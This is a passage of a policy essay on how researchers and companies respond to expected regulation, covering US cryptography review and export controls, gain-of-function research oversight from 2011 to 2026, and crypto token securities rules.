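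Davida was the group's only dissenter. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would be a first step towards a compulsory one, and that the NSA would use the group's report as evidence for controls. This is a version of the ratchet effect, in which researchers who cooperate make a stricter rule easier to impose. His fear was reasonable after the secrecy order, but the government never made the scheme compulsory.

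The NSA was not satisfied either. It worried mainly that a "blockbuster" paper reporting a radical breakthrough might slip through and do serious damage. Because journals received manuscripts at the same time as the agency, their reviewers could learn of a breakthrough before the NSA objected. Submission was also voluntary, and authors who expected an objection had the most reason not to submit. The count of two troublesome papers out of 46 may therefore understate how many the field produced.

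Accounts differ on what happened next. The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) describes the procedure as still in effect, with only a few requests for changes and no apparent long-term chilling effect on research. Inman recalled that it broke down after about a decade, as the uses of cryptography multiplied. By 1999, according to Banisar, almost nobody without ties to the NSA still submitted papers. These accounts are compatible if the procedure formally continued after most researchers had stopped using it. In that case, the apparent lack of a chilling effect is weak evidence about whether review works, because few papers were being reviewed.

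Wallerstein had pointed out in 1982 that cryptography suited such a scheme unusually well. The field had only a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked with one another, and the agency reviewing their work understood the subject.

### Export controls

The government had much firmer control over exports. It put encryption on the US Munitions List, alongside weapons, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell most encryption products abroad. No law restricted the use of encryption inside the United States.

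The length of a product's key, measured in bits, largely determined whether the product could be exported. Each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. In January 1999 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, used a $300,000 machine and a network of computers to find a 56-bit key in less than a day. At that speed, a search for a 40-bit key would take about a second.

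For most of the 1990s, the United States generally limited commercial encryption exports to 40-bit keys, with exceptions for banks and some foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* (2001) traces how the government loosened this limit. In late 1996 President Clinton moved control of commercial encryption exports from the State Department to the Commerce Department. A company could then export 56-bit products if it promised to develop "key recovery" within two years. In key recovery, a third party holds a spare key, which the police can obtain with legal authority. Products that already had key recovery could use keys of any length. In 1998 the government stopped requiring this promise for 56-bit exports.

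Companies complained that it was impractical to make one version of a product for Americans and a weaker one for everyone else. In a 1996 study, the Commerce Department and the NSA acknowledged that export controls may have discouraged American software producers from improving the security of their general products. A company that never builds a strong version has nothing to hide or move abroad, but its American customers also get weaker protection.

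### Development abroad

The rules prohibited Americans from helping foreigners develop strong encryption without permission, but did not stop an American company from selling a product that foreigners had developed by themselves. In May 1997 Sun Microsystems, a large Californian computer maker, announced a plan to sell security software with 128-bit keys, written by Elvis+, a Russian company founded by scientists from the Soviet space programme. Sun owned 10 per cent of Elvis+. Distributors in other countries would ship the software so that it never came under American jurisdiction, as Bank (1997) reported in *Sun's Selling Of Encryption To Skirt Policy*. Jim Bidzos, the president of the encryption company RSA Data Security, called the plan "blatant and in-your-face", which he meant as praise. He predicted that if the government did not stop Sun, its competitors would do the same.

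Sun had not discussed the plan with the government beforehand. Humphrey Polanen, the manager responsible, denied that the aim was to subvert export law and said it was to serve customers, according to CNNfn's *Sun may evade U.S. ban* (1997). The Commerce Department began to examine whether Sun had given Elvis+ technical help, which would have brought the software under export controls. The NSA asked both companies for the source code (Gage, 1997, *NSA Requests Source Code From Elvis+*).

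Ten months after the announcement, Sun had still not released the product. Its lawyers thought it could go ahead without permission, and a Sun vice-president said there were signs that officials had found nothing irregular. But Sun sold many computers to the federal government and said it wanted to be a "good citizen" (Clark 1998, *Sun Holding Off On Plans to Market Encryption System*). Such a supplier can lose much more than a fine, so the government could delay the plan without proving that Sun had broken any rule. While the inquiry held Sun back, Polanen resigned to run a new security company in Europe with the founder of Elvis+. He took on much of the Russian development team, and the work continued beyond American control.

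RSA Data Security was more careful, and negotiated with the Commerce Department for months before opening a subsidiary in Brisbane in January 1999. An earlier plan to fund encryption research by Chinese government scientists had stalled. According to American Banker's *Australia Deal Sets Stage for RSA Encryption Parley* (1999), the subsidiary could sell products with keys of any length, as long as they contained no American technology and no American employees worked on them. RSA hired two Australians, Eric Young and Tim Hudson, who had already written a widely used free program for securing web traffic. Tech Monitor reported Bidzos's argument that production abroad was the only way to compete with foreign rivals such as the Irish-British company Baltimore. A Wired article excerpted by Linux Today gave hiring Young and Hudson as a second motive.

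The Californian company C2Net had used foreign development before RSA and Sun did, according to a post by Broiles (1999) to a cryptography mailing list. These companies moved work abroad to escape a rule already in force, and a rule that was only expected would presumably have a weaker effect. They did so openly, with press announcements, because they needed customers to know about the products. RSA also designed its subsidiary with the regulator's help.

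The ban on American assistance prevented RSA from sending its own engineers to Brisbane, so the company offshored the work by paying foreign experts to build a separate product. The ban kept American knowledge in the country, but it also led RSA to fund foreign expertise.

### How much development went abroad?

Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) provide the best count of encryption products made outside the United States in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*, a survey published by George Washington University. They found 805 products from 35 countries, 149 more than in December 1997, an increase of 22 per cent in about 18 months. At least 167 used strong algorithms with keys longer than 56 bits. Britain made the most products, with 139, followed by Germany with 104. Some foreign companies advertised that American products meant red tape and possibly weak encryption.

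Brokat, a German firm founded in 1994, is the clearest example of a company that benefited from US export controls on encryption. It sold German banks stronger encryption than they could get in the export versions of American web browsers. By 1998 it had 250 employees and half the European market for internet banking software. Encryption brought in at most 10 per cent of its revenue, because it had used its position to sell other banking and commerce software. This account comes from a committee that advised the US government on encryption exports and included industry representatives.

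The survey was part of a political campaign against export controls, which weakens it as evidence about them. Americans for Computer Privacy, a coalition that lobbied against the controls, paid for part of the survey, and two of the five researchers worked for Network Associates, an American company that sold encryption software. The count may still be correct.

Hoffman and colleagues counted products, not sales, so an obscure program carried the same weight as a market leader. They found most of the new products through web searches, and some of the increase may reflect better searching. Mexico's total rose from one to six because they discovered one company with five products.

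The internet was growing very fast in the same period. Most of the new products protected e-mail and network connections, which companies would have developed for the internet under any export policy. A comparison with American products would help to separate the effects of regulation from those of the internet, but Hoffman and colleagues did not update the American figures in their survey. The 1997 count had found 963 products in the United States and 656 elsewhere. They expected the American number had risen too, and suggested further economic research to separate the two effects.

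The 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA concluded that American software still dominated world markets. It also found that every major country producing commercial encryption controlled exports to some extent, so foreign companies faced restrictions too. This study also had sponsors with a stake in the outcome, and it was three years old by the time of the survey. Even so, it found that customers sometimes chose foreign products because they seemed stronger, though customers had no way to check whether they were.

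The controls probably helped some foreign companies. Brokat is a convincing case, although it was never an American project that moved to Germany. But most of the 805 products came from foreign companies serving a growing market, and the survey does not show how many would have existed without the controls. The few documented American cases are therefore more relevant than the total to the question of how many developers a rule drives abroad.

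### PGP and the Senate bill

Philip Zimmermann, a software engineer in Colorado, responded to an expected rule by giving his work away. In January 1991 Senator Joseph Biden introduced a crime bill, S. 266, with a clause that the FBI had requested, stating that makers of communications equipment should ensure that the government could obtain the plain text of messages when the law allowed. The clause was a "sense of Congress", a statement of opinion without legal force. An official description attached to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 266* (1991) explained that the clause would not change wiretap law.

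Zimmermann took it as a warning of stricter laws. He had been writing a program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which would let ordinary people encrypt their e-mail, and had half-formed plans to build a business around it. He put those plans aside and worked on the program day and night, according to Brookings' *How Joe Biden Accidentally Helped Us All E-Mail in Private*. In *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary* (2001), he recalled missing five mortgage payments in the first half of 1991. In early June he sent the program to two friends, who put it on the internet for anyone to copy.

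Phil Zimmermann wrote in *Author's preface to the book* (1995) that he was in "a race against time" to release PGP before such software became illegal. He made it free to prevent the government from suppressing the technology later. Copies that people have already made cannot be recalled, even if a court orders a company to stop selling the program.

Zimmermann had nothing to gain from hiding PGP, because he wanted people to use it to protect their mail. Like the owners who cut their trees before woodpeckers arrived, he did something irreversible while it was still legal, or seemed to be, and lost something by hurrying. He gave up a possible business and released code that he later described as inelegant.

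The Senate clause Zimmermann feared was dropped before the end of June 1991, after protests from industry and civil liberties groups. If he had waited a few weeks, he would have had no immediate reason to hurry. His wider fear was justified, though. Banisar describes a draft law from early 1992 that would have required every encryption product used with American communications systems to be registered and meet government standards. In 1997 two House committees approved amendments to ban encryption inside the United States unless the government approved it, but the bill later died.

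Most of the evidence about Zimmermann's motives comes from Zimmermann, who became a prominent campaigner and had reason to present the release as a political act. The release came less than five months after the bill, which supports his account. But he had written part of the code as early as 1986, so the bill probably had more effect on when he released PGP and what he charged for it than on whether he wrote it. He also had other worries. A week before the release he discovered a rival e-mail standard with powerful backers, and he briefly considered giving up. RSA Data Security, which controlled patents on the methods he used, had refused him a free licence, according to *Cypher Wars*, a magazine article of the time.

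Secrecy followed only after prosecutors became involved. After PGP spread abroad, the government opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had broken the export law. In the 1995 book he left out the name of Hal Finney, who had worked on the second version, because Finney was an American living within reach of US prosecutors. He also avoided saying that he wanted the program to spread around the world, because, as he explained in *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary* (2021), that would have helped a prosecutor prove intent. The government dropped the case in early 1996. The program and its code were public throughout, but the investigation led him to conceal information about who had helped and why.

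The book took advantage of a gap in the rules. It contained the complete source code of PGP, printed so that a reader abroad could scan it and rebuild the program. Officials found it politically awkward to ban the export of a book that anyone could find in a library, and they had already let another book of encryption code leave the country. Hecker (2000) explains in *Overview of U.S. Encryption Export Regulations (1999)* that the later Commerce Department rules still exempted printed code but required a licence for the same code on a disk. Zimmermann was relabelling software as a book, but he did it in public and applied to the State Department for approval.

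Some developers considered avoiding the export rules by publishing a program without encryption but with a slot where foreigners could insert their own. The rules treated such a program as encryption software too.

### The 2000 liberalisation

The government dropped most of its controls on encryption exports in January 2000. Companies had lobbied against them for years, and in May 1999 a federal appeals court had ruled that the restrictions on source code violated the constitutional right to free speech. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export products with keys of any length to private customers almost anywhere, after a technical review. A company could start exporting 30 days after submitting a complete application, unless officials told it otherwise. Sales to foreign governments often still needed a licence, and the ban on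 exports to seven countries, including Iran and North Korea, remained.

Complying had meant losing most foreign customers for a company with a strong encryption product. It now meant some paperwork and a month's wait, so companies had little reason to hide a product from the regulator or to build a second development team abroad to avoid the controls. From mid-January to the end of September 2000, officials processed 680 requests to review products with keys longer than 64 bits, while licence applications over the whole financial year fell by 37 per cent, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001). The requests show that companies were willing to disclose strong encryption to the government when this helped them sell it. They do not prove that companies had been hiding these products before, since many had had no prospect of exporting them.

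The rules were even looser for published source code. A developer could put encryption code on the internet without review, as long as nobody had to pay a fee to sell products based on it. The developer only had to e-mail the government the web address, or send a copy of the code, by the time of publication, and did not have to check who downloaded it. Source code that a developer kept private still needed a review before export.

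The new export rules reversed the incentive to keep encryption code private. Programmers had previously risked prosecution by putting such code on the internet, but now publishing it was the easiest way to export it legally. Mozilla, an open-source web browser project, soon benefited. Mozilla reported on a question-and-answer page that, after the change, the main legal obstacle to adding encryption was RSA's patent. The patent remained a problem for some months, so the export rules had not been the only thing holding the work back.

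The government had little control left to give up when it granted the exemption. In its own report for 2000, it acknowledged that controls on open-source encryption were harder to enforce than controls on proprietary products. It could reward publication because it had largely accepted that strong encryption would spread. A regulator that still needs to keep a technology out of foreign hands cannot offer developers the same incentive to publish.

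In 2021 the Commerce Department stopped requiring even an e-mail notification for most published encryption code. According to *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*, a law firm's summary, notification is still required for code that uses non-standard cryptography, which generally means unpublished methods that no recognised standards body has approved.

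## Gain-of-function research on pathogens, 2011 to 2026

Whether a US rule covers research on dangerous viruses depends largely on what an experiment might produce, and the first person to judge that is usually the scientist who wants to do it. There is no numerical threshold to check, whereas an American software company in the 1990s could usually tell from the length of an encryption key whether it needed an export licence. A scientist who expects a slow review or a refusal therefore has a reason to conclude that the rule does not apply.

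### What the term covers

In genetics, a gain of function is any change that gives an organism a new or stronger ability. In the policy debate, the term usually means research that makes a pathogen (a microbe that causes disease) more dangerous, for example by helping it spread. Scientists do this research to predict how viruses will evolve and to design vaccines, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, a news report from CIDRAP at the University of Minnesota. Critics fear that a modified virus could escape from a laboratory, or that somebody could use a published study to make a weapon.

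Virologists also use the term "gain of function" for many low-risk experiments, according to *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work*, a history of the dispute in Undark magazine. Some experts prefer to call the riskiest work "gain-of-function research of concern." Michael Imperiale, a virologist who has advised the government, estimates that perhaps a dozen laboratories in the world do this work, a handful of them in the United States.

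Even a narrow definition leaves room for argument. Nobody knows exactly what a modified virus will do until the experiment is over, so a rule that applies beforehand has to rely on a prediction. People also disagree about what to compare the new virus with. If a team strengthens a weakened strain, the result may be more dangerous than the strain they started with but less dangerous than the virus already infecting people.

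### A voluntary halt, a funding pause and a review committee

In 2011, two teams with US government funding announced that they had made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between mammals. In January 2012, researchers working on the virus agreed to pause for 60 days while the public and governments discussed the risks. They resumed only a year later, according to Yandell's *Regulating Dangerous Research*. Meanwhile, a federal advisory board that had first wanted journals to leave out some details of the studies voted for full publication.

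In the model by Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, an industry can avoid a law by restraining itself first. The virologists restrained themselves, but the government still issued rules in 2012 for funded research that others could misuse to cause harm, and it extended them to universities in September 2014. The extended rules required scientists to tell their employer if their project raised concerns, and the employer decided whether to tell the government (Medical Xpress, 2014). A White House official justified this by saying that scientists know their research best. Officials checked a few hundred projects on the 15 pathogens covered and found a handful that met the criteria.

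A series of accidents at government laboratories in the summer of 2014 made stricter rules more likely. Dozens of staff at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have been exposed to anthrax, and forgotten vials of smallpox virus turned up in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. That October the Obama administration stopped new federal funding for gain-of-function studies of influenza and certain coronaviruses while it worked out a policy. The pause lasted more than three years and, Undark reports, held up some influenza projects that officials later judged low-risk.

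In December 2017 a review framework called P3CO (Potential Pandemic Pathogen Care and Oversight) replaced the pause. It applied to projects reasonably expected to create or use an enhanced pathogen likely to spread uncontrollably among people and make them seriously ill. The funding agency, in practice NIH, decided which proposals to refer to a committee in the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). By early 2023 the committee had reviewed three projects.

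So few reviews could mean that hardly anyone proposes such experiments, or that scientists and NIH read the criteria narrowly. One scientist who went through the process described it to Undark anonymously, for fear of a public backlash. The scientist's team had applied to NIH in February 2022 to study mutations that made a weakened form of the COVID-19 virus cause more disease in animals, though it still did not replicate as well as the original strain. The team argued that the work did not need special review, but NIH overruled it. The team spent hundreds of hours on the documents the committee wanted, for which there was no template. In July 2024 the committee rejected the proposal, partly because so much time had passed that the results might no longer be useful.

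NIH did not read the criteria narrowly in this case. But a colleague who hears that a proposal failed after more than two years has good reason to design or describe their own so that nobody refers it for review.

### The order of May 2025

The Biden administration published a broader policy in May 2024, to take effect a year later. COGR, an association of research universities, said it would "vastly" expand the number of agents and experiments that required review. On 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to start, President Trump signed an executive order that paused federally funded dangerous gain-of-function research. Officials had 120 days to write a new policy, according to the University of Minnesota's *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*. They took more than 14 months, during which researchers knew that a stricter rule was coming but not what it would cover.

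NIH started stopping projects before the new policy existed, so virologists had no chance to finish early, as some North Carolina landowners had done by draining their wetlands in the months between a proposal and a rule. In June 2025 NIH announced terminations and suspensions "effective immediately" (NIH 2025). It also gave everyone with an NIH award until 30 June to search their own portfolios for projects that met the definition (NIH, *News & Announcements*). A scientist who reported a project could therefore expect it to lose funding, at least temporarily.

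By July NIH had suspended more than 40 awards, and a letter from its principal deputy director, Matthew Memoli, listed another 172 for possible suspension. The Treatment Action Group (2025), which campaigns for research on HIV and tuberculosis, counted at least 22 tuberculosis studies among the suspended awards. Many of them were about how the bacterium already resists antibiotics or evades the immune system, and some were attempts to weaken it.

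NIH's own staff disagreed about which projects belonged on the list. In a statement reprinted in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, NIH said that staff at its infectious-disease institute, the NIAID, had identified projects that might qualify and then "inappropriately" removed some they judged safe. Memoli ordered them to submit the full list. The Treatment Action Group cites a Washington Post report that he added nearly a dozen tuberculosis studies that NIH's reviewers had considered safe. On one account, the staff narrowed a category they had no authority to narrow, and on the other, a political appointee overrode experts. Both accounts could be true, because the order asked for projects that could *potentially* qualify and the staff judged which ones did.

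### The policy of July 2026

The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". Such research seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes with a biological agent:

- more harmful effects
- weaker immunity to it, or less effective vaccines
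- resistance to treatment, or an ability to evade detection
- greater stability or easier spread
- a change in which species or tissues it infects
- a more susceptible population of people, animals or plants
- the return of an eradicated or extinct agent

Research is banned only if it has an outcome on this list and is also capable of "significant negative societal consequences", such as a surge of patients that overwhelms hospitals. If a project only has the potential for such an outcome, a single independent review body must examine it before an agency can fund it. "Potential" means experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely.

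The earlier rules relied partly on lists of named pathogens, which were easy to apply but missed anything not listed. The new policy can cover any pathogen, but almost every term in it requires judgement. ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a summary from the HHS office for emergency preparedness, calls the policy a "single, clear standard" that replaces several subjective ones. But Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted tighter control of this research, thought agencies could apply it anywhere from too permissively to too restrictively, according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest for environmental journalists.

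Much therefore depends on the guidance each agency must write. The policy gives two deadlines for it, one of 120 days, which ended on 17 November 2026, and one of 180 days, which will end in mid-January 2027. In July, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) gave the shorter deadline and said flagged projects would stay paused until NIH had set its own requirements. These do not seem to have appeared by late November. Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes with entries up to 16 November, still described them as pending. Scientists whose projects NIH suspended in the summer of 2025 have now waited well over a year to learn which rule applies to them.

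### How relabelling works

Under the 2026 policy, the scientist in charge of a project must state in writing whether it meets the definition. The university certifies the answer and the funding agency checks it. If the scientist answers no and nobody objects, the review body does not examine the project. Earlier rules also began with an assessment by the scientist or the funder. If either reads the definition narrowly, a project can stay out of review without anyone hiding the experiment.

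The inequality used earlier for hiding a capability fits this choice with small changes. Suppose that a grant is worth 100 to a scientist and that a flagged proposal has a chance p of losing it, through refusal or delay. If the scientist does not flag the proposal, there is a chance q that somebody later overrules the decision, and the scientist then loses the grant and pays a penalty F. A narrow reading costs almost nothing in itself, so it pays if

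p × 100 > q × (100 + F)

If there is no penalty for a judgement that a reasonable person could defend, a scientist benefits from reading the policy narrowly whenever flagging the work is more likely to lose the grant than a narrow reading is to be detected. This was roughly the situation under P3CO. The U.S. government has now raised both the chance of detection and the penalty. The review body may audit up to 25 per cent of negative answers each year, and a scientist or university that violates the policy can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. If a scientist values that funding five times as much as the grant, and would lose both if caught, a 25 per cent chance of detection makes the expected loss from a narrow reading 1.5 times the value of the grant, so flagging is always better. At 5 per cent, the expected loss is 0.3 times the value of the grant, and a narrow reading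 is better if flagging has more than a 30 per cent chance of losing the grant.

The audit figure is a maximum, and an auditor may agree with the scientist, so audits alone could leave q well below 25 per cent. Colleagues may matter more, because the policy makes compliance "material" to federal payments, a term from the False Claims Act. That law allows the government to recover three times its losses from anyone who obtained money through false statements, and an insider who sues on the government's behalf receives a share. A laboratory technician who knows that a negative answer was dishonest therefore has a financial reason to report it.

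Scientists can also be penalised for failing to recognise dangerous research when it arises unexpectedly, as well as for lying about it. This makes both carelessness and honest mistakes riskier for them. A cautious scientist might then stop working on the subject, or flag every doubtful project, which could overwhelm the review body.

A project may avoid review because of concealment, an honest disagreement about the definition, or a failure to ask. Concealment means that someone believes the rule applies and hides the relevant facts from its enforcers. In an honest disagreement, officials know the facts, but people interpret the rule differently. Someone who fails to ask has usually not considered whether the rule applies or has assumed that it does not. The three best-known American disputes involve different mixtures of these causes.

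### The EcoHealth Alliance and Wuhan

The EcoHealth Alliance, a New York non-profit, received an NIH grant in 2014 to study bat coronaviruses and passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. In 2016 NIH staff wrote that some of the planned work seemed to fall under the funding pause. EcoHealth's president, Peter Daszak, replied that it did not, because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. He offered to stop at once and tell NIH if a modified virus grew more than ten times as well as its parent virus. NIH agreed and wrote a similar condition into the grant.

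Up to this point the dispute involved no concealment, because NIH, the funder, knew what EcoHealth planned, asked whether the rule applied, and approved a narrow reading under which it did not. Both had an interest in that reading, since EcoHealth wanted to continue and NIH had already chosen to fund the project.

In October 2021 NIH told Congress that mice infected with one modified virus had become sicker than mice infected with the original, and that EcoHealth had not reported this immediately, although the grant required it to. EcoHealth answered that it had included the result in its April 2018 annual report and that NIH had raised no concern. EcoHealth submitted its next annual report almost two years late. It said that NIH's online system had locked it out, which NIH disputed. In 2023 the HHS inspector general found that EcoHealth had missed reporting requirements and that NIH had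 not monitored the grant effectively.

Anthony Fauci, then head of NIAID, told the Senate in 2021 that NIH had never funded gain-of-function research in Wuhan. Senator Rand Paul accused him of lying. Three years later another senior NIH official, Lawrence Tabak, testified that NIH had funded such research in the general sense of the term, but not in the sense used by the regulations. This is a fair description of the legal position. It also explains why many people who heard Fauci's answer felt misled, since most would not have known that the term had a regulatory meaning.

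The clearest evidence of concealment concerns letters and e-mails. According to Undark, congressional investigators found that one of Fauci's senior aides had written to Daszak and others from a private e-mail account to try to keep the messages out of reach of freedom-of-information requests. HHS suspended EcoHealth's funding in May 2024 and barred it from federal funds for five years in January 2025. Democrats on the House committee also criticised EcoHealth's reporting, but stressed that the investigation had found no evidence that EcoHealth's research started the pandemic.

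### The Boston University study

In October 2022 researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a laboratory-made virus that combined features of the original strain of the COVID-19 virus and the milder Omicron variant. The combined virus killed 80 per cent of infected mice, while the original strain killed all of those infected with it and Omicron killed none. Newspapers reported that the university had created a deadlier virus.

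The university denied that this was gain-of-function research, because the new virus was less deadly than the original strain. Critics compared it with Omicron, which was then spreading around the world and was much less dangerous to mice. Both comparisons are accurate, so the data could not settle the dispute unless the rule stated which virus to use as the baseline.

The university and its funder, NIAID, also disagreed about whether the university should have told the agency about the work. An NIAID official told the news site STAT that the grant applications and progress reports had not made clear that the team would do these experiments, and that the agency would have wanted to discuss them first. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and that NIAID grants had supported only tools and equipment. Its biosafety committee and the city's public health commission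 had approved the study.

Concealment is a poor explanation for this case, because the researchers published everything themselves and named the NIAID among their funders. The university does not seem to have asked the agency for an opinion. It had little reason to, since it had no duty to ask if its account of the funding is right, and asking might have led to months of review.

### The mpox proposal

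In September 2022 Bernard Moss, a senior NIAID scientist, told the journal *Science* about a planned experiment on mpox, a relative of smallpox that was then spreading in many countries. Some biosecurity experts feared the work could make the circulating strain more lethal. The House Energy and Commerce Committee asked NIH and HHS for details.

In a June 2024 report, the committee's Republican staff wrote that officials had insisted for well over a year that nobody had formally proposed the experiment, although documents showed that an NIH biosafety committee had approved it in 2015. HHS and NIH then maintained that scientists had never carried it out. The staff wrote that they had received no documents proving this, and accused the agencies of misleading Congress. HHS replied that the committee was looking for a problem where there was none, and that NIH followed strict safety rules.

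Almost no outside rules applied to the mpox proposal in 2015. Mpox was not among the 15 agents covered by the rules on misuse, and the funding pause applied only to influenza and certain coronaviruses. NIH employed the scientist, funded the work and reviewed the proposal, so nobody outside NIH had to agree that the work was acceptable. The approval itself therefore broke no rules and did not involve relabelling the work.

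The later statements to Congress are harder to excuse. If the staff report is right, officials gave investigators a false account of a project when they could have checked the facts in their own files. Someone may have hidden the approval on purpose, or the people answering the letters may not have looked for a seven-year-old decision. One party's staff wrote the report in an election year, and they wanted to take the oversight of such research away from the NIAID. Still, officials could have ended much of the argument by producing the approval at the start.

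### How much research is there to relabel?

Three disputes are too few to show how often scientists avoid review. Imperiale's estimate to Undark of perhaps a dozen laboratories worldwide is a better guide to the scale. If he is right, P3CO may have led to few reviews mainly because few experiments qualified.

The estimate is weaker evidence about relabelling than it seems, because it is one virologist's judgement and depends on which research he counts as being of concern. It could also miss laboratories that describe such work in other words or do not publish it, and a scientist who wanted to escape review would have reason to do either.

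So few projects qualify that a handful of wrong answers could cause reviewers to miss a large share of the most dangerous work. Broad rules, on the other hand, mostly affect scientists who aren't doing such work. A numerical trigger, like the compute thresholds proposed for AI, would leave less to interpretation, but nobody has found a number that measures how dangerous a virus would be before it is made.

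### Private money and work abroad

The federal rules work mainly through grants. A company that takes no federal money can do research that the government would refuse to fund, subject to other laws such as the controls on handling certain pathogens. The U.S. government acknowledges in the first footnote of the 2026 policy that stopping all such research would require a new statute. A group of agencies is to explore rules for privately funded work, so private laboratories now face the prospect of regulation too.

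The gap is narrower at universities, because nearly all of them need federal money. An institution that receives federal life-science funds must look for potential gain-of-function research that other sources pay for, and report it to its main federal funder every year. Under this rule, a university could no longer decide not to tell the government about research because it used its own money, as Boston University did in 2022. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes broader rules on laboratory safety, which would cover all research involving biohazards at any institution with NIH funding, whoever pays for the research. Institutions without federal funds are only "strongly encouraged" to set up similar oversight, but are warned that not doing so may count against them if they apply for money later.

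Similar rules for synthetic DNA also apply only to scientists with federal grants, who will have to buy it from suppliers that screen their orders. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees* urges Congress to extend the requirement to everyone else.

There is little evidence that scientists have used these gaps to escape regulation. In the best-known private project, a Canadian laboratory announced in 2017 that it had recreated horsepox, a virus thought to be extinct. Tonix Pharmaceuticals, an American company, had paid for the work because it wanted a safer smallpox vaccine. The US funding rules did not apply, but the laboratory was already in Canada, and the researchers published what they had done. Private investors have shown more interest in editing human embryos than in such research, and US law also bars federal funding for embryo editing.

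The Wuhan grant is a poor example of offshoring, because it began several months before the funding pause and the viruses EcoHealth wanted to study live in Chinese bats. The pause also applied to American-funded research abroad, which is why NIH questioned the work in 2016. The 2026 policy goes further and forbids federal funding for any life-science research in "countries of concern".

The anonymous scientist who spoke to Undark pointed out that "these rules aren't everywhere" and wondered who would do the work if American-funded teams did not. The worry is reasonable but remains a prediction, since nobody seems to have documented an American team that moved abroad or turned to a private funder because of these rules. Encryption companies had foreign customers who would pay for a product made overseas, whereas a virologist would have to replace NIH, the world's largest public funder of biomedical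 research, and find another high-security laboratory. Other governments have rules too. In 2012 Dutch officials made Ron Fouchier, the leader of one of the bird flu teams, obtain an export licence before he sent his paper to an American journal.

Private work is also harder to see, because NIH publishes the grants it awards but companies need not announce what their laboratories study. The lack of known cases is therefore better evidence about university scientists than about companies.

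### Scientists who give up the work

Scientists have complained much more often that the rules drive people out of the field. Undark describes the case of Seema Lakdawala, an influenza researcher who had already cut back her work with dangerous pathogens by the time she opened a laboratory at the University of Pittsburgh in 2015. Two years later she received a shipment of weakened bird flu viruses. The university's safety officers believed the viruses fell under special regulations and brought the police to confiscate them. The FBI called, and Lakdawala hired a lawyer. She says the university eventually accepted that the viruses were not dangerous, but the university maintains that it followed proper procedures. Lakdawala says virologists now avoid experiments that could matter for public health.

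Andrew Pekosz of Johns Hopkins University had all his laboratory's work on seasonal influenza put on hold, although he was not proposing to create a new virus. Anice Lowen of Emory University described "soft and unpredictable" changes in what funders and reviewers expect, which can ruin a student's project two or three years after it begins. These changes often come without a new rule, so young scientists have to guess which subjects will still be acceptable when they finish their doctorates.

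After the 2025 suspensions, ASM, the main American society for microbiologists, organised a letter warning that NIH's actions threatened to drive researchers out of their fields. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, told a reporter she thought the 2026 policy was "intended to put a chill" on infectious-disease research in general, according to SEJ.

Most of this evidence comes from people whose work the rules restrict, and none of it measures how many scientists left or what they would have discovered. Their accounts are still credible, because they describe specific delays and the government has confirmed many of the suspensions. The rules are meant to stop some research, so whether the loss is harmful depends on whether the abandoned experiments were dangerous. The tuberculosis suspensions suggest that many were not.

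Virologists have also become quieter in public, but regulation is only one possible reason. Felicia Goodrum of the University of Arizona told Undark that many colleagues hesitate to speak about these issues, mostly because they fear harassment and retaliation. Some had read online that they deserved to die, and a milder rule would not remove this reason for staying silent.

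## Cryptocurrency exchanges abroad and mining after China's ban

Cryptocurrency businesses can move abroad much more easily than virologists can. An exchange, where customers trade bitcoin and other digital tokens, is mostly software and can register in almost any country. Bitcoin mining, the computation that keeps the currency running, needs machines and cheap electricity, but many places have both.

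### Which tokens are securities

Anyone who sells securities, such as shares or bonds, to the American public must normally register the sale with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and publish detailed information about the business. For years it was unclear which crypto tokens this covered. The answer depended on a test from a 1946 Supreme Court case about William Howey, who sold plots of orange grove in Florida and offered to tend the trees and sell the fruit for the buyers. The Court held that this arrangement was an "investment contract", which is a type of security. Under the Howey test, an arrangement is an investment contract if people put money into a common enterprise and reasonably expect profits from the essential managerial efforts of others.

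Selling tokens to pay for building a network is much like the investment contract in *Howey*. A few years later, the network may run without the team that built it, and people may use the token simply to make payments. Paul Atkins, who became the SEC's chair under President Trump, argued in *Speech by Chair Atkins on The Securities and Exchange Commission’s Approach* (2025) that the investment contract has ended by then and that most tokens now trading are not securities. He rejected the view, common in the years before, that a token once sold in this way remains a security forever. Under President Biden, the SEC had policed the industry aggressively, according to NPR's *A Trump-backed crypto bill just suffered a bruising defeat in the Senate* (2026).

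Token issuers were waiting to learn whether decades-old securities laws applied to them. In the hiding model, p was the chance that the SEC or a court would decide that they did, rather than the chance of a new statute.

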